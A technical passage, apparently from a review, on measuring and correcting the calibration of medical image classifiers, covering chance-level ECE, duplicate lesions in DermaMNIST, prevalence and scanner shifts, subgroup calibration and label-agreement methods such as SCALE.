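Temperature scaling can raise ECE even without sampling error, because it minimises NLL, which gives confident mistakes more weight. For example, a network might make 1,000 two-class predictions, 900 with 80% confidence and 100 with 99.9% confidence. If it is right on exactly 80% of the first group and 95 of the second, ECE is 0.5%, because only a tenth of the predictions are miscalibrated, by about 5 points.

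The five confident mistakes raise the best temperature to 1.13. This lowers the extreme confidences from 99.9% to 99.8%, and the 900 confidences that were already correct from 80% to 77.4%. NLL improves from 0.485 to 0.483, but ECE rises to 2.9%.

Which result is better depends on how the probabilities are used. If a clinic acts automatically on predictions above 99%, the five mistakes matter most, and a single temperature barely helps with them. If doctors mainly use the middle of the range, the network was better before temperature scaling. Unlike either summary number, a reliability diagram with the number of cases in each bin would show the problem.

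### Which earlier failures survive the comparison with chance

The same formula helps interpret the lung CT results of Gao and colleagues, who used 10 bins, only five of which can contain predictions when there are two classes. On the roughly 1,070 NLST test patients, chance can produce an ECE of up to 1.7%, which was the cross-entropy network's ECE both before and after temperature scaling. On the two outside cohorts, a calibrated network that was right 70% of the time could have an ECE of about 8% on the 96 UCD patients and 7% on the 155 UPMC patients. After temperature scaling, the cross-entropy network's ECE was 6.7% on one and 6.5% on the other, so any remaining miscalibration was too small to detect. The 2.4-point rise for the focal-loss network on UCD is within the chance variation of about 3 points.

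Label-aware smoothing still fails by this standard, because it left the cross-entropy network's ECE at several times the chance level on both outside cohorts. The error from focal loss on NLST before scaling is also far too large to be noise. Small samples can explain most reports that temperature scaling did not help, but not why some training methods worked on CIFAR-10 and failed on CT.

### Bins and classes

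The number and type of bins change ECE even when the predictions stay the same. A calibrated network that is right 85% of the time on 156 images would have an ECE of about 8.9% with 15 equal-mass bins (each holding the same number of predictions) and 5.1% with five. Fewer bins reduce the noise but let overconfidence and underconfidence cancel within a bin.

*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) simulated datasets whose true calibration error was known and compared that error with the binned estimate. The estimate could be too high or too low. At each sample size, one number of bins gave the least bias, and that number grew with the sample. Equal-mass bins gave less bias than equal-width ones. In *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, Futami and Fujisawa (2024) derived upper bounds on the bias for both kinds of bin and used them to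 find the number of bins that minimises it. The common default of 15 bins does not change with sample size, and it suits 45,000 photographs better than 156 ultrasound scans.

The estimator in *V-ECE* avoids upward bias by fitting a recalibration function on some of the cases and measuring how much it improves the predictions on others. If the function fits badly, the estimate is too low, so a result near zero on a small sample may mean only that there were too few cases to detect the calibration error.

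Top-label and positive-class ECE also have different chance levels on the same two-class task. Confidence in the predicted class ranges from 50% to 100%, so it fills at most eight of 15 equal-width bins, whereas the probability of disease can fill all 15. If predictions are spread evenly over the available bins, chance ECE is about 1.4 times as high for the positive class. Positive-class ECE, which Koyun reported for the two-class tissue tasks, will therefore tend to be larger than top-label ECE, even before counting the errors that top-label ECE hides. Koyun's rankings also depended on one regularisation setting, so differences of a point or two between papers mean very little unless the papers share the bins, the type of ECE and the training setup.

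Some comparisons within a single paper are also uneven. On the colorectal images, Güneş reports ECE with temperature scaling for the new network but without it for the competing networks.

### Repeated images of the same lesion

The sample size in the formula for chance ECE is the number of independent cases. If a test set has two images of every lesion and the network makes the same prediction for both, 2,000 images carry about as much information as 1,000, and chance ECE is about 40% higher than the formula gives for 2,000 cases. Repeated images are a bigger problem when they appear in both the training and test sets.

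The 10,015 images in HAM10000 show only 7,470 different lesions, because doctors photographed about a quarter of the lesions more than once, from another angle or at another magnification. Abhishek, Jain and Hamarneh (2024), in *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets*, found that 641 lesions have pictures in both the training and the test set of DermaMNIST, the MedMNIST version of HAM10000. At least 641 of the 2,005 test images, or 32%, therefore show a lesion that is also in the training set. Another 332 lesions appear in both the training and the validation set. Yang and colleagues say that they made their random splits by patient, but that cannot be true of the DermaMNIST split.

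Abhishek and colleagues did not measure calibration, but the overlap probably makes a network look less overconfident than it is. A network tends to be confident and correct on a lesion it has already seen, so its accuracy on the test set overstates its accuracy on new patients. Recalibration cannot reveal the problem, because the validation set has the same overlap and the temperature fitted to it also suits the test set. Hekler and colleagues used this split, so their skin images, on which recalibration worked as well as on photographs, are the least reliable of their four collections in this respect, despite having the largest test set.

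The published corrections do not show how much the overlap inflated accuracy. When Abhishek and colleagues moved the repeated images into the training set and retrained the networks, ResNet-18's accuracy on the smallest images rose from 73.5% to 82.5%. The move gave the network more training images and changed the test set. It may also have made the test set easier by removing proportionally more melanomas than nevi, since HAM10000 has about 1.8 images per melanoma and 1.2 per nevus. But they describe the mix of diagnoses as quite similar after the move, so this can be only part of the explanation.

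Later studies have handled the problem better. Güneş split the skin images by lesion. Xu and colleagues kept one image per lesion, which left 754 test images. Chance ECE for that many images is about 4% with 15 bins. Their skin network had an ECE of 9.3% before their two-temperature scaling and 7.5% after it, so some real miscalibration remained. Aboshosha and colleagues combined two versions of a public mpox collection and searched them for near-identical pictures. They found 95 pairs, most of them the same photograph under two file names, and confirmed that each pair was in the same fold.

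### What a medical evaluation should report

Clinical statisticians faced these problems long before neural networks, and their usual summary of calibration needs no bins. They fit a line to the outcomes on the log-odds scale:

log-odds of disease = a + b × log-odds of the predicted probability

Perfect calibration gives an intercept a of 0 and a slope b of 1. Predictions are too extreme if the slope is below 1 and too moderate if it is above 1. Statisticians fix b at 1 and fit a alone to find out whether the model overestimates or underestimates risk on average.

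For a two-class network, the line has the same form as Platt scaling, so the slope shows how much temperature scaling could correct and the intercept shows what it would leave uncorrected. In the melanoma model described earlier, the intercept would show an error that top-label ECE does not detect.

A slope also comes with an ordinary confidence interval. With 156 images and an accuracy of 85%, a perfectly calibrated network's estimated slope would usually fall between about 0.75 and 1.25. An interval that wide shows that the test set cannot settle the question. Researchers should compute such intervals by resampling whole patients, since resampling single images would treat two pictures of one lesion as independent evidence.

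Authors who still want to report ECE can also report the range that a perfectly calibrated model would get by chance on the same test set with the same bins. To estimate this range, they can draw random outcomes from the model's own probabilities, which makes the model calibrated by construction, then compute ECE and repeat the process a thousand times. This takes seconds and needs no new data.

TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for reporting studies of clinical prediction models, calls for studies to report calibration as well as discrimination, with confidence intervals, including for important subgroups of patients. Metrics Reloaded, a framework published the same year for evaluating medical image analysis, recommends choosing measures that fit the clinical problem over the habitual ones. A common rule of thumb among clinical statisticians is that a detailed calibration curve needs at least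 200 patients with the disease and 200 without it. The ultrasound test set is far smaller, with 156 images in all.

A study should also report results at the decision threshold. One measure is net benefit, which counts the true positives and subtracts the false positives, weighted by the threshold t:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t / (1 − t)

where TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives among n patients. At the melanoma threshold of 1/13 described earlier, each false positive counts for a twelfth of a true positive. Suppose 80 of 1,000 lesions are melanomas, and a model sends 300 for biopsy, 70 of them melanomas. Its net benefit is 0.070 − 0.230/12, or about 0.051. A biopsy of every lesion would score 0.003.

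The mpox study shows why the threshold needs its own check on test data. In each fold, Aboshosha and colleagues chose a threshold on the validation images to keep precision (the share of positive predictions that are right) at 80% or more and recall (the share of mpox cases found) at 85% or more. On the test images, the average of the seven networks met both targets in only one fold of five, and its recall ranged from 69% to 95%. The thresholds ranged from 0.32 to 0.49, so two clinics that took theirs from different folds could have ended up with quite different tests.

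## What happens when the hospital, the scanner or the share of sick patients changes

A model that is well calibrated at one hospital can be badly calibrated at the next because the patients and machines differ. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) distinguishes two changes that need different repairs. Under label shift, the prevalence changes but each disease looks the same on the images, and a short calculation can restore calibration. Under conditional shift, the appearance changes, for instance because the new hospital uses another scanner, and the hospital usually needs its own labelled images to restore calibration.

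### Correcting a probability for a new prevalence

Let π be the prevalence among the patients on whom the developers trained and calibrated the model, and π′ the prevalence at the new hospital. Bayes' rule, written in odds, gives

P(disease | image) / P(no disease | image) = [P(image | disease) / P(image | no disease)] × π / (1 − π)

The term in square brackets is how much more often such an image comes from a sick patient than from a healthy one. If the disease looks the same at both hospitals, this term stays the same and only the prevalence term changes. Dividing out the old prevalence odds and multiplying by the new ones gives the correction:

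new odds = old odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)]

The correction can be large, as in the lung CT cohorts of Gao and colleagues. Of the 5,344 NLST patients, 606 had cancer, so the odds of cancer were 606/4,738, or 0.128. At the outside hospital UPMC, 78 of 155 patients had cancer, so the odds were 78/77, or 1.013, which is 7.92 times as high. If only the prevalence differs between the two groups, a scan with a correct risk of 30% in NLST has odds of 0.429 there and 0.429 × 7.92 = 3.39 at UPMC, which is a risk of 77%.

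A two-class network produces its raw scores on the log-odds scale, where the correction adds log 7.92 = 2.07 to every patient's score. Temperature scaling instead divides the scores by a temperature, and the table gives the temperature each patient would need to match the correction.

| Correct risk at NLST | Correct risk at UPMC | Temperature needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 29% | 3.4 |
| 10% | 47% | 17 |
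| 30% | 77% | −0.69 |
| 50% | 89% | None |
| 80% | 97% | 0.40 |

No single temperature fits any two of these rows. The 30% prediction has to rise above 50%, which would require a negative temperature, and that would rank the healthiest patients as the sickest. Platt scaling with a = 1 and b = 2.07 corrects every row. With more than two classes, the equivalent correction adds log(π′ₖ/πₖ) to the logit of each class k.

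A prevalence shift can also make the network overconfident in one prediction and underconfident in the other. At UPMC, it would predict "no cancer" for the 10% patient with 90% confidence and be right 53% of the time. It would predict "cancer" for the 80% patient with 80% confidence and be right 97% of the time. As in the earlier melanoma example, these errors partly cancel in top-label ECE.

The real cohorts differed in more than prevalence. Discrimination does not depend on prevalence, yet the cross-entropy network separated the classes much less well at both outside hospitals. Gao and colleagues describe both outside cohorts as matched case-control studies that include cancers found by accident as well as by screening. Matching makes patients with and without cancer more alike, which changes what "no cancer" looks like on a scan. It also fixes the cancer share at about half, which no screening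 clinic would see. Prevalence can therefore explain only part of the networks' ECE of 10% to 13% at these hospitals before recalibration.

The formula has the same weakness when the share of sick patients falls. In the full CT arm of NLST, where about 4% had cancer, the correction would lower a 30% risk to 12%. That figure is only rough because Gao and colleagues used only patients with biopsies. Most other participants probably had no suspicious nodule, and their scans looked different too.

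### Simulated prevalence shifts in 30 medical tasks

Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) ran the main experiment on this problem in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*. They collected 30 public classification tasks with 1,200 to 121,583 images each, covering X-rays, MRI, endoscopy, microscopy and retinal photographs. For each task they set aside 30% of the images to represent the new hospital. From these they drew test sets in which the most common class was between 1 and 10 times as frequent as the rarest. In a two-class task, the rarer class makes up half of the images at a ratio of 1 and 9% at a ratio of 10.

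They compared unadjusted networks, temperature scaling and affine scaling, which combines a temperature with one offset per class. They also fitted both recalibration methods with weights. In the weighted version, each calibration image of class k counts as

w(k) = share of class k at the new hospital / share of class k in the calibration set

In the CT example, each patient with cancer would get a weight of 4.44 and each patient without cancer a weight of 0.56, so calibration on the NLST set would work as if half of its patients had cancer.

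Calibration error, measured class by class, generally grew with the size of the prevalence shift, and only weighted affine scaling kept it close to zero over the whole range. The weights are needed because offsets fitted on unweighted images reflect the original prevalence. On the two-class tasks, weighted affine scaling also cut the error rate by an average of 25% compared with no recalibration. Decision thresholds tuned on the original data did not transfer to the shifted data.

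The method needs an estimate of the new hospital's prevalence but no labelled images from it. Godau and colleagues repeated the experiments with slightly wrong estimates and still found good calibration. Larger errors have a bigger effect, and estimating the UPMC prevalence at 40% instead of 50% would move the patient with an original prediction of 30% to 69% instead of 77%.

This was a favourable test, because the shifted images came from the same collections as the training images and each disease looked the same by construction. It shows that the correction works when its assumption holds, but researchers seldom apply it. Godau and colleagues found 53 studies from 2020 to early 2023 that used the same data, and only one explicitly mentioned recalibration.

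### Class shares in two official test sets

A prevalence shift can go unnoticed in a benchmark. Hekler and colleagues found that recalibration helped less on retinal scans and children's chest X-rays than on photographs. Both sets of medical images come from a dataset that Daniel Kermany and colleagues published in 2018. MedMNIST takes its validation images from that dataset's training set, where the class proportions differ from those in the test set.

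| Collection | Class | Share in the original training set | Share in the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal scans | Normal | 47% | 25% |
| Retinal scans | Abnormal new blood vessels | 34% | 25% |
| Retinal scans | Swelling from diabetes | 10% | 25% |
| Retinal scans | Drusen (fatty deposits) | 8% | 25% |
| Children's chest X-rays | Pneumonia | 74% | 62.5% |
| Children's chest X-rays | Normal | 26% | 37.5% |

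The change in class shares has a small effect on the chest X-rays. Where 90% is the correct probability of pneumonia on the validation images, the correct probability on the test images is 84%. For a normal X-ray, 90% becomes 94%. These errors partly cancel in top-label ECE, and the remainder is probably no larger than the 3% to 4% that chance alone produces on 624 test images. The change in class shares is therefore a poor explanation for the weak recalibration on these images.

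Differences in the share of each diagnosis matter much more on the retinal scans. If a network correctly gives a validation image a 90% probability of being normal and a 10% probability of drusen, the correct probabilities for the same image in the test set are 60% and 40%. A network that recognises 98% of normal scans, 97% of those with new vessels, 90% of those with swelling and 75% of those with drusen would be 95% accurate on the validation images and 90% accurate on the test images, even though the diseases look the same in both sets. A temperature fitted on the validation images would suit the higher accuracy and could leave the network overconfident on the test images by several percentage points.

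A mismatch of this size could by itself make a sound recalibration method look weak on the retinal scans. We can't tell whether it did, because it affects only scans on which the network is uncertain, and Hekler and colleagues do not report how many there were. The same mismatch in a collection of photographs would cause the same problem.

### Estimating the new prevalence without labels

A hospital that does not know its prevalence can estimate it from the model's own predictions. Suppose a model flags 80% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones at home, and flags 31% of all patients at the new hospital. If the disease looks the same there, the prevalence is

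π′ = (0.31 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.30

The estimate fails when the scanner has changed as well. Suppose the true prevalence is 10%, but the new scanner makes the model flag 20% of healthy patients. The model then flags 26% of all patients, and the formula gives a prevalence of 23%. Correcting the probabilities with that figure would multiply every patient's odds of disease by a further 2.7, even though those odds are probably too high already.

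*Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2026) points out that methods that correct for a change in prevalence assume the images within each class look the same as before, which is no longer true when the scanner changes. A hospital therefore has to find out whether prevalence, the images or both have changed before it corrects anything. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) proposes a test that estimates the new prevalence, adjusts for it and compares the old and new data again. If the differences disappear, prevalence was the cause. If they persist, the images have changed, and a further comparison of the model's outputs shows whether prevalence changed too.

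### The same slides on five scanners

Scanning the same glass slide on several machines isolates the effect of the scanner. In *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) did this with breast cancer slides from 384 patients at one Stockholm hospital, using five scanners, two of them the same model. They trained classifiers for tumour grade and three routine tumour markers on top of 14 pretrained networks with fixed weights, using an American collection from more than 40 sites. Thirteen of the networks had been pretrained on pathology images and one on ImageNet.

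AUROC stayed largely similar across scanners, but for most pairs of scanners, the same slide received systematically different probabilities. The two scanners of the same model agreed almost perfectly. Agreement on the predicted class ranged from about 0.4 to 0.85 depending on the network and task, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two networks trained on images with captions, CONCH and its successor, were generally the most stable, though not the most accurate. Newer and larger networks were not reliably more stable.

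Thiringer and colleagues compared predicted probabilities across five scanners, not with the true diagnoses, so the probabilities could agree on all five and still be miscalibrated. But if the average probability differs between two scanners, the predictions for at least one of them are miscalibrated. Calibrated probabilities must average out to the share of patients who have the condition, and that share was identical on all five scanners.

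If a change of scanner shifts a model's predicted probabilities but the model still ranks patients in nearly the same order, a separate correction for each scanner can remove most of the calibration error. A correction fitted on one scanner cannot do this for the others. Neither can a formula that adjusts for prevalence, because the share of sick patients has not changed.

### Retinal photographs and blood cells from other clinics

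When a model moves to another clinic, the patients, the equipment and the ranking of its predictions usually all change together. Poyrazer, Yağcı and Erten (2026), in *How well do frozen foundation models transfer?*, studied such a move in screening for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. They trained small classifiers on the fixed outputs of three networks to decide which eyes need referral to a specialist, using 3,662 photographs from India for training and 1,744 from France for testing. The networks were MedSigLIP, trained on medical images and text; RETFound, trained on 1.6 million retinal images; and EfficientNet-B0, trained on ImageNet.

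Sharma and Tapadiva (2026), in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, tested 15 networks with fixed weights on photographs of white blood cells. They trained linear probes on one collection and tested them on three others, which differed in microscope, stain and laboratory. In both studies, the temperature was fitted on the home data. The blood-cell row averages the results over all 15 networks and the three outside collections.

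| Task | Network | ECE at home | ECE outside | ECE outside, home temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinopathy | MedSigLIP | 1.5% | 11.3% | 10.9% |
| Retinopathy | RETFound | 2.1% | 8.4% | 8.6% |
| Retinopathy | EfficientNet-B0 | 2.4% | 16.3% | 14.9% |
| Blood cells | Average of 15 | 0.4% | 35% | 32% |

All the networks were well calibrated on data like their training data, so the fitted temperatures were close to 1 (between 1.02 and 1.28 for retinopathy) and had little effect on data from elsewhere. Chance alone would produce an ECE of only about 2% on the French photographs, even allowing for the two eyes of each patient, but the networks were overconfident by roughly 5 to 15 percentage points in most confidence bins.

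The fall in prevalence explains part of the retinopathy result, since 40.6% of the Indian eyes needed referral and only 26.2% of the French ones. If nothing else had changed, an 80% probability of referral in India would correspond to 67% in France. But a fall in prevalence makes a network underconfident when it predicts "no referral", and the overconfidence in France was general. AUROC also dropped from 0.98 for all three networks to 0.92 for MedSigLIP, 0.75 for EfficientNet-B0 and 0.70 for RETFound. When Poyrazer and colleagues trained classifiers for all five grades of the disease, the two weaker networks tended to assign severe cases in France to the healthy grade. Correcting for prevalence would have lowered the probability of disease in those eyes still further.

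RETFound's ECE of 8.6% was the lowest of the three, but it mostly reflects predictions close to 50% from a network that separated the French eyes poorly. The Brier score, which here counts only the probability of referral, was 0.185 for RETFound, 0.182 for EfficientNet-B0 and 0.127 for MedSigLIP. Giving every French eye a risk equal to the prevalence, 26.2%, would have scored 0.193, so RETFound and EfficientNet-B0 did barely better than that. Specialised pretraining did not guarantee good transfer, since RETFound ranked the French eyes less well than EfficientNet-B0, which was pretrained on photographs of everyday objects. MedSigLIP's lead may be partly due to its larger input images, which have four times as many pixels.

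In the blood-cell study, temperature scaling failed because the temperature was fitted on the home data. When Sharma and Tapadiva fitted it on labelled cells from the outside collection instead, ECE fell from 35% to 7%. One temperature could therefore remove most of the overconfidence, whereas in the CT example no temperature could be right. A laboratory with a new microscope can benefit a great deal from temperature scaling if it labels some of its own cells first. Lowering ECE does not improve the classification, however. Macro-F1, which averages precision and recall over the cell types, had fallen by 34% to 72%.

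Sharma and Tapadiva also tested repairs that need no labels. Their 18 test scenarios combined the three outside collections with six mixes of cell types. A standard method that estimates the new class shares from the model's predictions lowered macro-F1 in all 18, by 0.035 on average. One would expect this failure when the images have changed as well as the class shares.

Another common fix rescales each of the network's output features by its mean and spread in the new collection. It helped when the cell types were evenly mixed and hurt when neutrophils dominated, as they do in real blood, because the mean then mostly describes neutrophils. Sharma and Tapadiva's version first predicts each cell's type, then gives every predicted type equal weight in the mean. It raised macro-F1 in all 18 scenarios, by 0.059 on average, and lowered ECE on outside data from 35% to 29%. Combining it with the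 temperature fitted on the home data lowered ECE to 25%, still about 60 times the ECE on the home data.

### Chest X-rays from another hospital

Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, trained two convolutional networks on 191,027 CheXpert X-rays and tested them on about 1,800 from MIMIC-CXR. They studied pneumothorax (air around a lung) and pleural effusion (fluid around a lung), and fitted a separate temperature for each network and finding on CheXpert's validation images.

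| Network | Finding | AUROC, home | AUROC, outside | Fitted T | ECE outside | ECE outside, home temperature | Confidence when wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Pneumothorax | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 2.2% | 2.8% | 83%, 86% |
| ResNet-50 | Effusion | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 18.1% | 18.1% | 72%, 76% |
| DenseNet-121 | Pneumothorax | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 4.9% | 4.6% | 79%, 82% |
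| DenseNet-121 | Effusion | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 10.0% | 10.5% | 70%, 74% |

Calibration at the new hospital depended heavily on the finding. The same ResNet-50 had an ECE of 2% for pneumothorax and 18% for effusion. Labeling may explain part of the gap, since Zhang and colleagues counted uncertain mentions as positive during training but excluded them from the external test. If the effusion probabilities were consistently too high, an offset could lower them but temperature scaling could not. The effusion ECE was 18.1% both before and after temperature scaling, which fits that explanation but doesn't prove it.

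Zhang and colleagues stress that temperature scaling raised the networks' confidence in their wrong predictions in all four cases, but this was inevitable because all four temperatures were below 1. The team fitted them on only 202 validation images, which it had also used to choose the best version of each network. That reuse tends to make the temperature too low. Radiologists had also labelled those 202 images by eye, unlike the training and outside images. The study is good evidence that a temperature fitted on a small, unrepresentative set can do harm at another hospital, but weaker evidence about temperatures fitted on thousands of images.

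Roschewitz and colleagues lowered the error on the same move between hospitals by using texture photographs, but none of their ten recalibration methods used the new prevalence. Prevalence changed in four of their eight tasks, including the chest X-rays, so their results don't show how much adding an offset would have helped.

### Skin tone, sex and other patient groups

A network can be well calibrated over all patients but poorly calibrated within each group. Suppose it gives a 20% risk to 100 men and 100 women, and 28 of the men and 12 of the women are ill. It is perfectly calibrated over all 200, but its risk is 8 percentage points too low for men and 8 too high for women. If the disease looks the same in both sexes and only its frequency differs, a separate offset for each sex corrects this. If the disease looks different between groups, as redness does on dark skin, the hospital needs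 labelled images from each group.

There is little evidence on how large such errors are. In dermatology, the obstacle is a shortage of images of darker skin. HAM10000 contains mostly light skin, and *CAMEO* (Attia and Mukherjee, 2026) built an outside test set of darker skin from the ISIC archive with only 100 images, half of them melanomas. On 100 images, a perfectly calibrated two-class network that is right 85% of the time would have an ECE of about 8% with 15 equal-width bins. That noise would hide a real difference of five points between skin tones. Comparing raw ECEs would also make the smaller group look worse.

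Their work also shows how a skin classifier can learn to use skin tone in its predictions. If doctors photographed one diagnosis more often on light skin, the network can treat the surrounding skin as evidence for that diagnosis, and its probabilities will then be wrong for patients with another tone. One of their baseline networks was trained on equal numbers of melanomas and other lesions, much like Mustafa and colleagues' mammography networks. If its probabilities fit the training data, a predicted risk of 50% corresponds to an actual risk of about 11% in the full HAM10000 collection, for every skin tone.

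*Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) compares calibration curves between groups of patients. Its classifiers use fixed outputs of MedCLIP, the model with poor logit scale in Sharifdeen and colleagues' benchmark. In PadChest, a Spanish collection, the pneumothorax classifier was badly miscalibrated for both men and women, and their curves did not differ. When patients were grouped by X-ray machine, the group with the fewest positive cases had the worst curve, so sample size may explain the gap. In an American collection, the pneumothorax classifier was overconfident for patients with and without a chest drain, slightly less so for those with one. Drains are used to treat pneumothorax, so a network can learn to recognise the tube instead of the disease, but untreated patients most need a correct probability.

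There is even less evidence for age and ethnicity. Comparing groups that researchers choose in advance can also miss errors that affect only a narrower group, such as older women scanned on one machine. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) proposes audits that use patients' outcomes to find where a model is miscalibrated, and includes chest X-rays among its applications.

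## Whether methods built for medical images do better

If medical images need their own calibration methods, those methods should beat temperature scaling on an ordinarily trained network, provided researchers tune both with equal care. Few papers run that comparison cleanly. Researchers have proposed several new losses for medical classifiers, as well as methods for handling expert disagreement and wrong labels, two problems common in medicine.

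### Labels that reflect how far pathologists agree

In the MHIST polyp collection, an image on which the seven pathologists split four to three gets the same majority label as one on which they all agreed, and ordinary training pushes the network towards 100% confidence on both. In *Calibrating Histopathology Image Classifiers using Label Smoothing* (2022), Jerry Wei and three other members of the MHIST team softened each label according to the votes. The simplest version is

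label for a class = (1 − α) · n/7 + α/2

where n is the number of pathologists who chose that class and α adds some ordinary label smoothing. Wei's team also tried an S-shaped curve and a piecewise rule made of two straight lines. The table gives the piecewise labels at the default setting of a later study, next to the plain share of votes.

| Votes for the class | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
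|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of votes | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Piecewise label | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.00 |

In that later study, *SCALE*, Liu and Hassanpour (2026) also repeated the 2022 experiment. They trained a ResNet on MHIST ten times with each kind of label and averaged the results.

| Labels used in training | AUROC | ECE |
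|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 84.5% | 9.1% |
| Ordinary label smoothing | 85.4% | 3.4% |
| Agreement, linear | 85.9% | 5.5% |
| Agreement, piecewise | 86.2% | 3.1% |
| Agreement, S-shaped | 86.1% | 3.0% |

The best agreement labels cut ECE by two thirds, but ordinary label smoothing, which ignores the votes, did almost as well. Liu and Hassanpour measured positive-class ECE with 15 bins on the 977 images of the MHIST test set. A perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of roughly 3% to 4% by chance on that many images, so the test set is too small to rank scores of 3.0%, 3.1% and 3.4%. AUROC was 0.7 or 0.8 points higher than with ordinary smoothing, so the votes may have helped the network separate the classes. The repeat did not include temperature scaling.

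### Imitating agreement labels

Most datasets don't record individual annotators' votes, so Liu and Hassanpour's five-step method, SCALE, generates artificial ones for a linear probe on a pretrained network's embeddings.

1. Train the probe on the ordinary labels.
2. For each class, pick the ten training images that the probe classifies most confidently. These are the anchors.
3. Pair every anchor of one class with every anchor of the other, which gives 100 pairs, and compute six evenly spaced points on the line between the two embeddings.
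4. Give each of the 600 points an artificial vote count according to its position. A point one seventh of the way from a precancerous anchor to a harmless one gets six votes for precancerous, the next gets five, and so on. The piecewise rule turns the votes into soft labels.
5. Retrain the probe on the original images with their ordinary labels plus the 600 points with their soft labels.

This resembles mixup but blends embeddings instead of images. It assumes that a point halfway between the embeddings of two clear cases represents an image that pathologists would disagree about.

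Liu and Hassanpour tested SCALE on MHIST with seven pretrained pathology models and a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. They also measured ECE separately on the 164 test images where the vote was four to three. The table shows averages over all eight networks.

| Method | ECE, all 977 images | ECE, 164 split images | Reduction on split images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5% | 19.1% | – |
| Temperature scaling | 3.1% | 17.5% | 8% |
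| Ordinary label smoothing | 3.0% | 15.1% | 21% |
| SCALE | 3.0% | 13.5% | 29% |
| Real agreement labels | 2.8% | 12.3% | 35% |

Overall ECE barely differed between the methods, and even the uncorrected ECE of 3.5% is about what chance would produce. Koyun's probes had higher ECEs on the same collection even after temperature scaling, so how the probe was trained again mattered more than which correction was used.

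The case for SCALE therefore depends on the 164 split images. With 15 bins, a perfectly calibrated model whose predictions were spread evenly would have an ECE of about 9.5% on them by chance. Liu and Hassanpour acknowledge that the subset is small but note that they averaged over ten random seeds and eight networks. Averaging removes variation between training runs but not the chance error in the test set, because every run used the same 164 images and labels.

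Selecting test images by how pathologists voted on them also makes a well-calibrated model look miscalibrated. Suppose a model gives 1,000 images an 80% probability of being precancerous, and 800 of them have that label, so the model is perfectly calibrated. The pathologists nearly split on 200 of the images, and 110 of those (55%) have the precancerous label. On these 200, the model appears 25 points overconfident. On the other 800, of which 690 (86%) are labeled precancerous, it appears 6 points underconfident. The model could avoid both errors only by predicting the pathologists' votes from the image alone. It can partly do so, since some polyps look borderline, but some of the disagreement comes from the pathologists themselves and can't be predicted from the image.

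A method that lowers confidence everywhere will therefore tend to improve ECE on the split images, whether or not it identifies them. SCALE probably works largely this way. In a linear probe, a point that blends two anchors gets the same blend of their scores. The 600 soft labels fit best when the anchors have a confidence of about 92%, so they mainly limit confidence on the clearest cases. When Liu and Hassanpour picked the anchors at random, ECE on split images still fell by 26%. They report ECE on the images with strong agreement only before any correction, so any harm from lowering confidence there is unknown.

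On two collections without recorded votes, the paper compares SCALE with ordinary label smoothing but not with temperature scaling. On PatchCamelyon, SCALE lowered the average ECE from 4.5% to 3.6%, while label smoothing lowered it to 4.0%. On BreakHis, a collection of 7,909 breast tissue images, SCALE lowered ECE from 5.2% to 4.2%, and label smoothing lowered it to 4.6%. The PatchCamelyon result is puzzling because the collection has 262,144 training patches, so at the default settings the 600 artificial points make up about 0.2% of the training data, and the paper describes no extra weight for them.

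The published figures are also more regular than separate measurements usually are. In the repeat of the 2022 experiment, all five AUROCs are exactly 0.2 points below the original values and all five ECEs are exactly 0.2 points above them. In the detailed MHIST results, accuracy is exactly 4.0 points below AUROC in all 35 rows for seven of the networks, and exactly 3.6 points below in all five rows for the eighth. Accuracy depends on one threshold and AUROC on the whole ranking, so the gap between them would normally vary a little. The repeat was also not independent, because Hassanpour is an author of both the 2022 study and SCALE. Another team should rerun the experiments before anyone relies on the differences between the methods.

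### Temperature scaling when some labels are wrong

Wrong labels can come from disagreement or from software that reads radiologists' reports. Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, studied what happens when the calibration set contains such errors.

A two-class network that gives every prediction a confidence of 90% and is right 90% of the time needs no correction. If 20% of the calibration labels are wrong, a prediction matches its label when both are right (0.8 × 0.9) or both are wrong (0.2 × 0.1), which happens 74% of the time. Temperature scaling would then fit a temperature of 2.1 and lower the confidence to 74%, leaving the network 16 points underconfident.

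The error is easy to reverse if the share of wrong labels, ε, is known. For k classes, when a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other classes,

true accuracy = (observed accuracy − ε/(k − 1)) / (1 − ε − ε/(k − 1))

In the example this is (0.74 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 0.90. Penso's method, Noisy Temperature Scaling, sorts the calibration images by confidence into bins of equal size and applies this formula to the accuracy in each bin. It then picks the temperature that brings the bins' average confidence closest to their corrected accuracies. The formula uses only an average over each bin, so no one has to identify the wrong labels. A more general version uses a table of how often each true class is recorded as each other class.

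Penso tested this by corrupting 20% of the calibration labels in three medical image collections. The table shows ECE on correctly labelled test images for a ResNet-50, averaged over three runs. ChestX-ray14 contains 112,120 chest X-rays, and PathMNIST contains small images of colon tissue. The last column shows the underconfidence the formula predicts if temperature scaling lowers the average confidence to the accuracy on the corrupted labels.

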